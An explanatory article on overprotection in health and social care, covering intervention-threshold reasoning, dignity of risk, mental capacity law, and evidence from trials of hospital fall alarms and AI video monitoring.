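# Overprotection by care and safety AI that minimizes a single risk

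## How minimizing one harm leads to overprotection

In health and social care, overprotection means restricting a person in a way that does them more harm than it prevents. Nurses, parents and relatives did this long before they had software, but alarms, risk scores and AI systems can make it routine, because the people who build and buy them often judge them by how much they reduce one kind of harm.

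*Sensible risk assessment in care settings*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a care home resident who walks to the local shop every day for a newspaper. The resident develops Alzheimer's disease and starts to forget the way back. The shop owner agrees to give a gentle reminder of the route with each purchase, staff at the home make checks, and the walks continue. If the home's managers were judged only on how many residents get lost, they could bring that number to zero by locking the front door, and the measure would not count the loss of the resident's daily walk.

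The count of lost residents is a *risk measure*, the number that designers build a system to reduce or that managers judge it by. Hospitals commonly use falls per 1,000 bed days. Locking the door also places a *burden of protection* on the resident. Such burdens can include lost movement, privacy, sleep, treatment or choice. Locking the door is a *restrictive practice*, which means anything people do to a person that limits movement, liberty or freedom to act. The Irish care regulator HIQA, in *Restrictive Practice Guidance DCD* (2019), treats such practices as infringements of fundamental rights but accepts that safety sometimes makes them unavoidable. Protection becomes *overprotection* when its burden exceeds the harm it prevents, taking the person's own values into account. For example, a resident who never cared for walking loses little when the door is locked.

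### The intervention threshold

A short calculation shows where protection starts to be worth its burden. Suppose a person faces a chance p of some harm over the coming year if nobody intervenes. A protective measure cuts that chance by a fraction r. The harm, if it comes, is a loss of size L, and the measure itself costs the person a burden c, in the same units as L. Without the measure the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is p × (1 − r) × L, plus c. The measure leaves the person better off only when

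p × r × L > c.

Dividing both sides by rL gives the *intervention threshold*, the level of estimated risk above which a system or its users should act:

p > c/(rL).

Suppose the harm is a loss of 100, the measure prevents one harm in ten (r = 0.1), and its burden is 0.5. The threshold is 0.5/(0.1 × 100), or 5%. A person at 20% risk gains 2 on average and bears a burden of 0.5. A person at 2% risk gains only 0.2 for the same burden, so the measure lowers their risk but leaves them worse off on average.

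If nobody records the burden, c is zero in the calculation. The threshold is then zero too, so everyone with any risk qualifies. Better prediction doesn't fix this. Even if the system knows exactly that 100 people have a 10% risk and another 900 have a 1% risk, all 1,000 qualify.

| People under restriction | Expected harms | Total burden | Total loss (harms × 100, plus burden) |
|---|---|---|---|
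| Nobody | 19.0 | 0 | 1,900 |
| The 100 people at 10% | 18.0 | 50 | 1,850 |
| All 1,000 | 17.1 | 500 | 2,210 |

Restricting all 1,000 people is the best policy if only harms are counted, but it is the worst of the three, worse even than doing nothing, once everything those people lose is included. Better risk estimates would not fix this, because the fault is in the objective.

Leaving out c also allows measures that hardly work. If r were 0.004 instead of 0.1, the threshold would be 125%, which nobody's risk can reach, so nobody should face the restriction. With c at zero, the threshold is still zero. In practice, limited staff time and money do stop the process somewhere, but that point depends on the burden on the provider and may be far from where the burden on the person would set it.

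Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived a probability of disease above which a physician should test and a higher one above which the physician should treat without testing. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues later framed the decision in terms of how many people one would be willing to treat to spare one of them the event. In the worked example that number is 100/0.5, or 200, and their formula gives 1/(200 × 0.1), the same 5%.

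*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) includes the patient's own values in the calculation of when to treat. Its example is rivaroxaban, a blood thinner given to people who have already had a clot in a vein. In the trial it draws on, 7.1% of patients on placebo had another clot, against 1.3% of those on the drug, a relative reduction of 81.2%. The drug also added a bleeding risk of 4.8%. If a patient considers a bleed as bad as a clot, treatment is worthwhile when the risk of another clot is above 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%. With the same drug and evidence, the threshold is 0.3% for a patient who considers a clot 22 times worse than a bleed.

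Djulbegovic and colleagues also give a real example in which the harm of treatment was counted as zero. They counted only deaths, and the trial had recorded none from bleeding. This narrow choice of outcome left no harm to weigh against the benefit of treatment, so the threshold fell to 0%. They thought this answer was formally correct but far from anything a patient would choose.

The formula assumes that a lost walk and a broken hip can be measured on one scale, which many people doubt. But a designer who doesn't put a figure on the burden is still making the comparison, because the system will then treat the burden as zero. Some designers, such as those of insulin pumps, include more than one loss in the objective.

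### How the burden drops out of sight

People often overlook the missing term, partly because the harm is delayed. When staff keep a person in a chair to prevent falls, the person loses strength and is then more likely to fall when standing up. If the measure in the worked example raises the person's later risk by half a percentage point, it adds 0.005 × 100, or 0.5, to the true burden and doubles the threshold to 10%. A risk metric that covers a single hospital stay omits the later falls and may count the restriction as a success. *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972) similarly argues that people who never face ordinary risks do not learn to handle them. Its argument rests on observation and includes no figures, so the size of the effect still needs to be established case by case.

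Harm is also recorded more often than restriction. A fall leads to an incident form, a call to the family and perhaps a lawsuit, but usually nobody files a report when someone is kept from taking a walk. HSE acknowledges that many care providers find it hard to avoid becoming risk averse, and lists fear of the consequences as one reason.

Experiments on malpractice suggest that AI advice can sharpen that fear. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,300 participants, who viewed radiologists as more culpable for missing an abnormality when AI had detected it. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were less likely to find radiologists liable if they had agreed with the AI than if they had disagreed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues'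 *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) cites American evidence that lay jurors more readily blame doctors who reject an AI recommendation. These findings concern radiology and treatment choices. Applying them to a nurse who thinks of switching off a bed alarm is an inference, but a fairly natural one, because nurses who override a high-risk flag answer for whatever follows, while those who obey it rarely answer for the restriction. Telling jurors the AI's error rates may be a partial remedy, since jurors in the Penn State work who knew them were less inclined to find liability.

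The number of falls on a ward is a fair sign of nursing quality as long as nobody is trying to lower the number for its own sake. Staff can lower it by helping patients walk safely or by keeping them in bed, and both count equally toward a target. If staff keep enough patients in bed, a low count no longer indicates good care, an effect economists call Goodhart's law.

Satisfaction can mislead in a similar way. For *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered accounts of 45 people with cognitive impairment who used health, memory-training and companionship apps with generative AI. They interviewed 31 directly and relied on doctors or relatives for the other 14. For almost all the mildly impaired users, the apps' protective features created new burdens or tensions with their autonomy. Accounts of people with severe impairment contained almost no such tensions.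 Meng and colleagues don't conclude that these users were content, because they might have lost the ability to object, lowered their expectations, or come to depend on relatives who operated the apps for them. The interviews can't show which explanation is right, but under any of them, a caregiver's report that an app works smoothly is weak evidence about whether it burdens its user or limits their autonomy.

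### False alarms, and who does the restricting

False alarms and overprotection are different faults, though they often occur together. A sensor that signals a fall when nobody has fallen is inaccurate. *Designing for Dignity*, an opinion article (Joseph, 2025), describes a pilot in California in which repeated false fall alarms led to unannounced social service visits to an elderly woman's home, until someone turned the system off. A more accurate sensor would have prevented those false alarms and the visits they caused.

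A system can have the facts right and still restrict too much. *Paternalistic AI*, a University of Oxford blog post on technology in aged care, describes a hypothetical digital assistant that has correctly logged its owner's wine on previous evenings. It advises the owner to put tonight's glass back in the fridge and go to bed, or it will notify family and physician. This would look absurd if the owner were thirty, and the post suggests it should look no better at eighty. It points to stereotypes of older people as likeable, forgetful and fragile, which designers can carry into their products.

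Systems also differ in whether the software or a person imposes the restriction. In the study by Meng and colleagues, one man tried to change the time of a reminder and found that the app required a second person's face recognition. Other apps sent abnormal health readings straight to caregivers, who then decided what to do. Hospitals use a good deal of this advisory software, called *clinical decision support*, which gives clinicians a score, an alert or a recommendation about a patient.

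Automatic locks and advisory scores need to be evaluated differently. An engineer can find a lock's threshold in its settings, but the threshold of an advisory score depends partly on how staff usually respond to it. On a busy ward, staff can treat a score meant to prompt a conversation as a reason to keep somebody in bed. Researchers therefore have to record what staff did as well as what the software displayed. The same problem can occur without machine learning, with just a pressure pad and a buzzer.

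### Dignity of risk, consent and capacity

Perske ran an association for children with intellectual disabilities in Omaha, Nebraska, and wrote his essay after a study tour of Denmark and Sweden. In Stockholm he found youth clubs whose disabled members had to learn the way from home to a city-centre clubroom before they could join in full. In Örebro he watched a 19-year-old with Down's syndrome work a punch press that could have crushed his hand, and met a foreman who trained deaf lathe operators to watch for breakdowns they could not hear. Perske wrote that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety", and he drew from these visits the idea of *dignity of risk*, which holds that respecting a person includes letting them take ordinary risks.

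He asked for a "fair and prudent share" of risk, in keeping with what each person could do, which falls well short of removing all protection. He gave no accident figures, and a visitor to a workshop meets the workers who have not been hurt. In *What Du Bois and I Know About Dignity of Risk*, Garland-Thomson (2022) is uncomfortable with his long-outdated vocabulary but draws on his argument to call for humility in medical predictions about disabled people's lives.

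The law of consent lends this idea some support. *Decision-making capacity* is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. An adult who has it may generally refuse protection, whatever the sum of p, r and L, although mental health law makes exceptions. Under section 1 of England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, others must presume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise. They must take all practicable steps to help the person decide before treating them as unable to, and they may not infer incapacity merely from an unwise decision. The official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* describe a right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions". Capacity depends on the decision and the time, as Derby City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains, so the same person may be able to choose a meal but unable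 to weigh a move into residential care.

When a person lacks capacity, those who act for them must act in their best interests and consider whether a less restrictive course would serve the purpose as effectively. The *least restrictive option* is the measure that achieves the protective purpose with the smallest limit on freedom. Which measure qualifies depends on how the purpose is worded. The locked door may well be the least restrictive way to ensure that no resident ever gets lost, but a word from the shopkeeper is enough if the purpose is for this resident to get home from the shop. Because the test only compares ways of reaching a goal, those acting for the person must decide whether the goal is worth its burden as part of their duty to act in the person's best interests.

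*What good is it making someone safer* (Kitzinger, 2022) describes a court case about T, a woman in her nineties with Alzheimer's disease and diabetes. T entered a care home after hospital treatment in 2020 and was asking to go home within a few weeks. Nobody disputed that she lacked the capacity to decide where to live. The local authority called an early return "reckless" and wanted more assurance about her blood sugar checks and mobility, while the local health commissioners thought her care was quite manageable at home. The judge gave most weight to her clear and long-standing wish and ordered a trial return, accepting that it carried risks. In effect, the judge counted the harm of keeping her in care as well as the probability of harm at home, which was the authority's concern. Kitzinger compares the case to a 2007 judgment in which Mr Justice Munby asked, "What good is it making someone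 safer if it merely makes them miserable?"

International law goes further. Under Article 12 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, measures affecting a person's legal decisions must respect their will and preferences, be proportional, last for the shortest time possible and undergo regular independent review. Under Article 14, a disability can never justify taking away someone's liberty. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities separates mental capacity, meaning a person's decision-making skills, from legal capacity, meaning the standing to hold rights and act on them. It holds that a deficit in mental capacity never justifies removing legal capacity. It rejects tests like the English one because they are applied in a discriminatory way and presume to see into the workings of a mind. For adults,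 it wants to replace "best interests" with the person's will and preferences, or the best interpretation of them, and it affirms a "right to take risks and make mistakes". English law still uses both the capacity test and the best-interests standard, though for T it leads to the same outcome as the Committee's approach.

Parents ordinarily give legal consent for young children. Good practice is also to seek *assent*, the agreement of a child or anyone else who cannot give legally valid consent. For disabled children, Article 7 of the Convention makes the child's best interests a primary consideration and gives the child's views due weight according to age and maturity. An infant's parents therefore decide alone, but if parents want software to read their fifteen-year-old's messages, her opinion should count, even where it does not settle the matter. Even when a parent consents, the child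 still bears the burden of being monitored, such as having to wear a sensor.

### The case for paternalism

Paternalism means limiting people's freedom for their own good without their agreement, and some of it is clearly right. A delirious patient who pulls out a drip is not taking the kind of risk Perske had in mind. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025) distinguishes between freedom from interference and the cognitive or physical ability to make sound decisions. Leaving people alone does not restore their autonomy if they lack that ability. Meng and colleagues found that protective features were necessary safeguards for people with severe impairment. One man with moderate impairment told them that restricted answers would once have made him angry but now suited him, because he could feel his mind slowing.

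The case for restriction is stronger when the harm is irreversible, because staff can later unlock a door but can't undo a death. The threshold formula, c/(rL), already accounts for this, since a larger loss L lowers the threshold. Raising L from 100 to 10,000 in the worked example lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.05%. English judges reason similarly. *G (A Child)* (2007) was a Court of Appeal case about whether a one-year-old girl should be placed for adoption. The court repeated Lady Justice Hale's principle that a fairly low chance of harm can justify acting if the harm is grave enough, while a trivial harm may not justify it even when almost certain.

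The same case shows how much analysis that principle requires. Everyone agreed that the parents were meeting the girl's needs at the time. She would come to the feared harm only if her parents' relationship broke down, her mother then collapsed under the strain, and the collapse affected her. The court did not estimate the probability of these steps, but at 30% each, the probability of all three would be 2.7%. The trial judge had referred to real risks and real dangers without working through each step, and the Court of Appeal sent the case back for a fresh hearing.

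Restriction is not always reversible, either. By the time of the hearing, T had spent well over a year in a place she wanted to leave. Her barrister pointed out that time is of the essence for someone in her nineties.

Defenders of protection can fairly reply that it often makes freedom possible. HSE describes a person with dementia, whose former job involved long walks, who kept walking away from a care setting. The professional team, the family and the person agreed on a tracker and personal alarm that would alert staff if the person got lost. A tracker reduces privacy, but for someone used to long walks, that may be a far smaller burden than a locked door.

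The weakest point of paternalism in practice is the judgement of capacity. An assessor who finds a choice foolish may come to treat it as proof of incapacity, which the English Act forbids. Capacity also varies between decisions and from month to month, while software settings tend to stay the same. A mildly impaired man of 67 complained to Meng and colleagues that his app kept sending him to his family over things he could decide himself: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." The rule he found demeaning might have protected a person with severe dementia, so one fixed setting for everybody with cognitive impairment will be wrong for one of them.

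## Fall alarms and cameras in hospitals

Falls are among the most common accidents in hospital, and some are fatal. *Alarm with care* (Turner, McNett and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of up to a million hospital falls a year in the United States. Many hospitals try to prevent them with alarms that sound when a patient starts to get up. Researchers have tested these alarms in at least eleven randomized studies, enough to estimate how much harm they prevent. The alarms' drawbacks for patients are much less certain, because few of those studies looked for them.

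### How falls became the number that counts

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, used to pay a hospital more when an injury during the stay made a patient costlier to treat. In October 2008 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, stopped these extra payments for eight complications it considered preventable, including injuries from falls. KFF Health News' *'Fear Of Falling'* explains that hospitals still receive the basic payment for the patient's care and lose only the extra amount. The Affordable Care Act later added a stiffer penalty, a 1% cut in Medicare payments to the quarter of hospitals with the worst record on falls and other complications.

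Neither rule penalizes a hospital for a fall that causes no injury. The first applies only when a patient is hurt. The second relies on a narrower score which, according to *Cost of Inpatient Falls and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, includes falls that break a hip but leaves out most other major injuries, even skull fractures. But CMS had also labelled falls "never events", a term for errors that should not happen at all, and many hospitals turned the label into a target of zero falls, including those that cause no injury.

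Three geriatricians, Inouye, Brown and Tinetti (2009), warned early on in *Medicare nonpayment, hospital falls, and unintended consequences* that the policy might do more harm than the falls it was meant to prevent. According to *Clarifying "never events" and introducing "always events"*, they argued that no set of guidelines had been shown to prevent hospital falls consistently. Falls often result from illness or from drugs that a patient needs, and they happen even where care is excellent. Hospitals under pressure to prevent falls without knowing how would probably let patients move less, use more physical restraints and buy new devices.

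They seem to have been right about the devices. The odds that nurses would use a bed alarm more than doubled after the rule took effect, according to records from four hospitals between 2005 and 2010. They seem to have been wrong about physical restraints, at least as hospitals count them. The share of patients in restraints fell from 1.6% to 0.6% across 734 hospitals between 2006 and 2015. Alarms may have replaced some belts and straps, as they had in American nursing homes after a 1987 law discouraged physical restraint there.

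Falls at the same 734 hospitals declined about two percentage points a year faster after the rule than before it, mostly in large teaching hospitals. Waters, Daniels and colleagues found no significant change in falls with injury, the kind the rule covered.

### How the alarms work

Most hospital fall alarms involve no AI. The most common kind is a pressure pad that sits under the patient on a bed or chair and works as a switch. When the patient's weight comes off the pad, a buzzer sounds in the room or a nurse's pager goes off. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls* (Stephen, Pu and colleagues, 2026) also describes floor pads, cords clipped to clothing, infrared detectors, sensors worn on the body and beds with built-in alarms. Nurses can often choose how much movement sets off a built-in alarm.

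An alarm prevents a fall only if someone reaches the patient in time. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) cites observations in which 52% of activations were false and staff took 65 seconds on average to respond if no nurse was already in the room. An unsteady patient can stand up and fall in much less time than that. Turner and colleagues report false alarm rates from 50% to 99%, and staff who hear false alarms all day become slower to respond.

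The burden a fall alarm places on a patient depends largely on what staff do when it sounds. A nurse might walk the patient to the toilet, or might tell them to sit back down for the fifth time that morning. The second response is a restrictive practice, even though the alarm itself doesn't physically restrain anyone, and it isn't recorded in fall statistics.

Hospitals use fall alarms for many patients, not just the unusually frail. In an audit of US nursing units, 531 of 1,489 patients had one switched on. Stephen and colleagues note that use followed the unit's custom more than the patient's risk factors. One hospital gave every patient an alarm until staff had assessed them as safe to walk alone, an approach it called "guilty unless proven innocent". In terms of the threshold rule, that hospital had set its threshold at or near zero.

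### Patients kept in bed

King, Pecanac and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Fall Prevention on Nurses and Care of Fall Risk Patients*, interviewed 27 nurses and nursing assistants about how the goal of zero falls affected their work. Managers sent them intense and repeated messages about falls. The nurses came to fear falls, tried to protect themselves and their unit, and restricted the movement of the patients most likely to fall, partly to make the messages stop. The interviews show how a target that an agency sets for hospitals can lead nurses to tell patients to stay put, though 27 interviews can't show how common this was.

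KFF Health News reported on Dorothy Twigg, who was in her eighties, lived alone and walked without help until a dizzy spell sent her to a hospital in Ohio. She spent three days in a bed with side rails and a motion alarm, allowed up only to use a commode beside it. She complained furiously to her cousin by phone. She then needed three months of rehabilitation before she could walk and look after herself again. The same thing happened at least five times in two years. Nothing in the story suggests that she fell in hospital, so each stay would count as a success by the usual measure.

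Her case is extreme, but older patients generally move very little in hospital. The most detailed recent measurements come from Tanner, Stoller and colleagues (2026), who taped motion sensors to the thighs of 89 patients with an average age of nearly 84 for *Accelerometry-derived physical activity patterns and clinical correlates in Swiss geriatric inpatients*. These patients walked for 19 minutes a day, or 2.1% of their waking time, and took about 1,280 steps. All of them could walk, with help if necessary, none was delirious, and the wards provided at least two therapy sessions a day, so patients elsewhere may well walk less. In Perth, Australia, Brown, Warne and colleagues (2025) found in *Sedentary behaviour and activity patterns of older adults* that patients took 657 steps a day and sat or lay down for almost 20 hours. Tanner and colleagues cite earlier work linking fewer than 900 steps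 a day to a substantially higher risk of functional decline.

Sick people walk less wherever they are, so illness causes some of this inactivity. *Variations in physical activity and sedentary behavior during and after hospitalization* gives some idea of how much the hospital adds. It followed 80 older patients with acute illness, who took a median of 728 steps a day on the ward and 2,207 in the week after discharge. The patients were presumably also recovering, and the comparison can't separate that from the effect of going home, but a threefold rise within days is large.

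Many older patients leave hospital less able than before they became ill. Giacomino, Hilfiker and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment tools and incidence of hospital-associated disability in older adults*, pooled four studies of 4,020 patients and found that 37% had lost independence in at least one daily activity, such as washing or dressing. They think the figure may be too high because it includes disability caused by the disease as well as by the stay. Nearly all the studies they reviewed had a high risk of bias. An earlier meta-analysis found a rate of 30%. Adachi, Kozuki and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between Hospitalization-Associated Disability and Functional Recovery*, found this disability in 34.4% of older patients in Japan, more often in those who started walking late. Very ill patients start walking late and recover badly, so this doesn't prove that walking earlier would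 have prevented the disability.

Falls targets are probably to blame for only a minor part of the immobility. KFF Health News cites a study in which older patients who had been able to walk shortly before admission spent 83% of their stay in bed, but the data were collected in 2006 and 2007, before the payment rule existed. Patients also hardly move in Swiss and Australian hospitals, which Medicare doesn't pay. *Hospital-induced immobility* reports that the rate of hospital-associated disability has stayed about the same for three decades, and points to a lack of chairs, time and assistance. Patients themselves mention pain, drips, catheters and the embarrassment of walking down a corridor in a flimsy gown.

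Falls targets did not create the problem, but they make it harder to solve. If a nurse helps an unsteady patient stand and the patient falls, the hospital counts the fall, but it usually doesn't count the benefit of getting patients up. The American Hospital Association's vice president for quality told KFF Health News that reduced mobility was a potential unintended consequence of the payment policy, but that she was hearing from the front line that "They're getting people up and moving." Hospitals have to report falls but typically don't track how often patients get up, so few could show whether the policy has reduced mobility.

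### The alarm trials

Alarms might justify even a heavy burden if they prevented many falls. In a trial published in 2012, researchers paired 16 nursing units in one American city hospital by fall rate and randomly chose one unit from each pair to receive training and technical support for using bed alarms more. The other units had alarms available, but nobody promoted them. Over 18 months and 27,672 patients, alarm use reached 64 days per 1,000 patient-days in the units that received training and support, and stayed below 2 in the others.

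This very large difference in exposure had no detectable effect on falls. The ratio comparing the two groups' changes in fall rates was 1.09, where 1 means no difference, and values from 0.85 to 1.53 were reasonably compatible with the data (the 95% confidence interval). Neither injuries nor the number of patients in physical restraints differed significantly. The trial covered a single hospital and was slightly smaller than planned, so it could have missed a modest effect.

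Hospitals kept using fall alarms after reviews of the early trials failed to settle whether the alarms reduce falls. A 2018 review found three randomized trials and called the effect uncertain, while a 2020 review found four and concluded that alarms increased falls by 20%.

Pu and colleagues therefore tested the opposite change, using fewer alarms, on 18 Melbourne wards that already had them. Planned reduction of an overused or ineffective practice is called *de-implementation*. The wards switched in pairs, each at the start of a randomly chosen month. Each pair was also randomly assigned either to reduce alarm use to under 3% of bed days or to try to eliminate it. The trial ran for ten months in 2023 and early 2024 and covered 157,037 bed days. Nurses could still use an alarm if they judged it necessary for a patient's safety.

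A trial of this kind tests for *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new practice is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. To set the margin, a committee of managers and clinicians from the hospitals discussed how many falls the alarms would have to prevent to justify their cost, the staff time they take and their effects on patients, such as lost sleep. A majority voted for 2 falls per 1,000 occupied bed days.

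This vote is one of the few cases in which people have explicitly quantified the burden of a protective measure. On a full 30-bed ward, 2 falls per 1,000 bed days comes to 22 falls a year. On the wards assigned to eliminate alarms, the share of patients with an alarm dropped by about 10 percentage points, or roughly 100 fewer alarm days per 1,000 bed days. If those 100 alarm days have to prevent 2 falls to be worthwhile, the burden of one alarm day equals about one fiftieth of the harm of a fall.

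People may reasonably disagree with that figure. It combines the hospital's expenses with patients' lost sleep, and the patients lying on the pads did not vote on it. Someone who thinks 22 extra falls a year is far too many would want a smaller margin. But the committee stated the figure before the results came in, and anyone who rejects it can substitute another.

On the wards that reduced alarms, the fall rate was 0.22 per 1,000 bed days higher than under usual practice. The trial could rule out an increase larger than 2.00, which was just inside the margin, so reduction narrowly passed. On the wards that eliminated alarms, the estimated increase was 0.90, and the trial could rule out only increases above 3.68. Whether eliminating alarms is dangerous therefore remains uncertain, because the data are compatible with both a substantial rise in the fall rate and a decrease.

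The wards did not follow the plan closely. Those assigned to reduce alarms met their target in 22 of 45 ward-months, and those assigned to eliminate them used none in 29 of 45. Nurses on the wards reducing alarms also more often placed patients where they could see them from outside the room. On the wards eliminating alarms, researchers less often found the call bell, table and phone within the patient's reach, and having these out of reach might itself lead to falls. But patients on those wards reported less sleep disturbance from alarms, the only clear change in the trial's secondary outcomes.

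### What the pooled evidence shows

*Systematic Review and Meta-Analyses of Mobilization Alarms for Prevention of Falls* (Haines, Stephen and colleagues, 2026) combined 60 comparisons from 56 publications. In the randomized trials, wards with alarms had 0.93 times as many falls as wards without them (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.04). For falls with injury, the ratio was 1.00. In absolute terms, the best estimate was 0.20 fewer falls per 1,000 bed days, or about two a year on a full 30-bed ward.

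It is instructive to set this estimate beside the Melbourne committee's price.

| | Falls per 1,000 bed days | Falls a year on a full 30-bed ward |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction needed to justify alarms (Pu and colleagues) | 2.00 | 22 |
| Best estimate of the reduction (Haines and colleagues) | 0.20 | 2 |
| Most favourable end of the range | 1.03 | 11 |
| Least favourable end of the range | an increase of 0.64 | 7 more |

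The best estimate of the benefit is a tenth of the burden the committee assigned to alarms, and even the most favourable end of the range is only about half. The comparison is rough, because the amount of alarm use on wards in the other trials differed from that in Melbourne. Still, anyone who accepts the pooled figures and defends routine alarms would have to argue that the committee overstated the burden at least twofold.

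When Haines and colleagues added the non-randomized studies, alarms looked effective. Hospital managers often prefer such studies as "real-world evidence", so the researchers examined why their results were more favourable. The most consistent factor was prospective registration, which means publicly recording a study's plan before collecting data. Registered studies found little or no benefit, while unregistered ones reported more favourable results.

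One reason may be when the studies stopped. If alarms lower the fall rate to a new level, the rates in the last few months of a study should vary around that level. In the unregistered studies, the last rates were unusually low. People may have stopped collecting data after a good run. The alarms could instead have begun to work better just as the studies ended, but that did not happen in the registered trials. Stopping after a good run needn't be dishonest, since a ward manager with no fixed end date will naturally write up a project when the results look good. Haines and colleagues cite simulations in which the freedom to choose the start and end of each period raised the chance of a spurious finding from 5% to 27%.

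After adjusting for these design features, they estimated a ratio of 1.02, or no effect. Neither the type of alarm nor the type of ward made a significant difference, although few studies covered some settings. The most favourable estimate, for dementia wards, came from a single non-randomized study, so a benefit there remains possible. Most of the randomized trials had a high risk of bias, often because they counted falls from incident reports. Several researchers worked on both the Melbourne trial and the meta-analysis. No one assessed their own papers, but a review by an unconnected group would be welcome.

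### What staff and patients think of the alarms

Fear of blame helps explain why nurses keep using alarms that hardly prevent falls. Stephen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies from hospitals and residential care, and this fear comes up repeatedly in the hospital studies. Nurses believed that managers and families would ask whether the alarm was on when a patient fell, and doubted that their hospital would defend them if it wasn't. For that reason, some used alarms they thought were useless. They felt this pressure even though the alarm was only a pad and a buzzer. The malpractice experiments with radiologists suggest a similar pressure to follow AI advice.

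Other nurses believe in alarms. One group in a randomized trial wanted to override the random allocation because they thought they knew better which patients needed an alarm. Staff also say that they need alarms because they are too short-staffed to watch everybody, but that alarms fail because the same shortage keeps them from responding. Considine, Berry and colleagues interviewed 12 nurses on a geriatric ward in Melbourne for *Nurses' experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care* (2023). Stephen and colleagues cite those interviews for the complaints that alarms are noisy, agitate some confused patients, and pull nurses away from patients without alarms.

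Much less is known about patients. Half of the 58 studies asked only staff, six asked only patients or families, and 13 asked some of both. The people most likely to have an alarm, those with cognitive impairment, are also the least likely to be asked about it. In only one study, all the participants had some degree of impairment. Pu and colleagues' 1,319 questionnaires from Melbourne also leave out patients who could not take part because of reduced cognitive capacity, so the finding on sleep comes from people who were probably better able than most to understand what the noise was for.

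Patients' answers also depend on how they are asked. In surveys, they mostly rated alarms as comfortable and unobtrusive, but in interviews, where they could describe the experience in their own words, complaints of feeling offended, restricted or watched far outweighed expressions of reassurance. Patients who ticked "comfortable" may have been rating the pad, while interviews are more likely to bring out what happened when they got up. Some patients set the alarm off on purpose because it brought a nurse faster than the call bell.

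In one study, 30% of patients and relatives considered a fall alarm a form of restraint, compared with 21% of staff. Consent was inconsistent. Some patients didn't know they had an alarm, and others thought hospital policy obliged them to accept it. Nurses sometimes respected a refusal and sometimes overrode it. Nurses also tended not to explain the alarm to patients with cognitive impairment, assuming they wouldn't understand, but those patients often noticed it and could misread its purpose. A short explanation takes little time, and without one a patient cannot give or withhold assent.

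In nursing homes, CMS regulates fall alarms much as it does physical restraints, and its inspectors expect homes to use alarms only when medically necessary and to keep reassessing the need. In hospitals, however, its payment rules encourage alarm use. Some nursing homes began removing alarms more than a decade ago, partly because staff had come to wait for the buzzer instead of learning what each resident needed. In one home that discussed such decisions with residents and families, falls were described as "less important than taking people's freedom away".

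### Cameras and predictive alerts

Hospitals are now adding cameras. In the older form of video monitoring, a technician watches several patients' rooms on a screen and calls a nurse, or speaks to the patient through a loudspeaker, when someone starts to climb out of bed. In the AI form, a machine-learning model does some or all of the monitoring. It classifies posture and movement in the image and sends an alert when a patient begins to sit up or move toward the edge of the bed. Predictive alerts come even earlier. A model trained on past patients' records combines factors such as age, drugs and diagnoses into a risk score, and staff decide how to respond to a high score. These scores are clinical decision support, whereas the camera is closer to a more capable bed alarm.

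Cameras may well work better than pads because they can detect movement before any weight leaves the mattress, which gives the nurse more time, and because a good model should raise fewer false alarms. Night is the obvious time to use them. *Preventing Patient Falls Overnight Using Video Monitoring* cites a four-year Italian study in which 46% of falls happened at night, when wards have fewer staff. But with fewer staff, nurses also take longer to arrive. If a nurse needs a minute to reach the room, ten seconds of extra warning won't prevent many falls.

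A risk score can show more accurately who is likely to fall, but it prevents falls only if staff act on it, and on many wards they respond by switching on an alarm. If the alarm has no effect, a better score won't justify the alarm's burden. A score that led to a medication review or a daily walk with a physiotherapist might prevent falls, but researchers would have to test the score and the response together.

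Emory Healthcare, a hospital system in Atlanta, expanded its AI monitoring in 2026 after a pilot that reported fewer falls. The result may be real, but findings by Haines and colleagues suggest that reports like this one need the most scrutiny. They found that non-randomized studies were more likely than randomized trials to come from the United States, date from 2016 or later and involve video. The non-randomized studies were also less likely to be registered or to follow a comparison group over the same period.

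Falls can drop sharply by chance in a short pilot. Suppose a ward averages 11 falls a quarter, and one fall doesn't make another more likely. Even if nothing changes, the ward will have eight or fewer falls in about 23% of quarters, which is more than 25% below its average. If ten hospitals each spend three months testing a useless camera on a ward like this, on average two or three will see a drop that large, and those are the ones most likely to announce it and buy more cameras. Wards that join a pilot because they have just had a bad spell will also tend to improve anyway.

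How much weight Emory's figures deserve depends on whether the hospital set the end date in advance, whether similar wards without the system improved over the same months, and whether anyone counted falls by a method other than incident reports. It also depends on whether nurses who answered the alerts helped patients walk or sent them back to bed.

Stephen and colleagues report that hospitals adopt video monitoring partly to save money, since one technician can replace several people sitting at bedsides. Staff still preferred having a person at the bedside. If a hospital replaces sitters with cameras and its fall rate stays the same, it saves money, but its patients lose someone who could have helped them walk to the window.

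### Counting steps as well as falls

The 2012 trial, the Melbourne trial and the 2026 meta-analysis did not include walking as an outcome. The Melbourne researchers came closest by measuring sleep, satisfaction and pressure injuries, which patients can develop by lying still. They found no change in pressure injuries. Considine and colleagues add that in earlier research, bed and chair alarms did not change patients' functional status, length of stay or quality of life. This is some evidence against the view that alarms themselves disable people. But perhaps alarms can't much reduce movement in patients who already move as little as those in Perth, or perhaps the studies were too small to detect an effect. It is hard to tell without measurements of walking.

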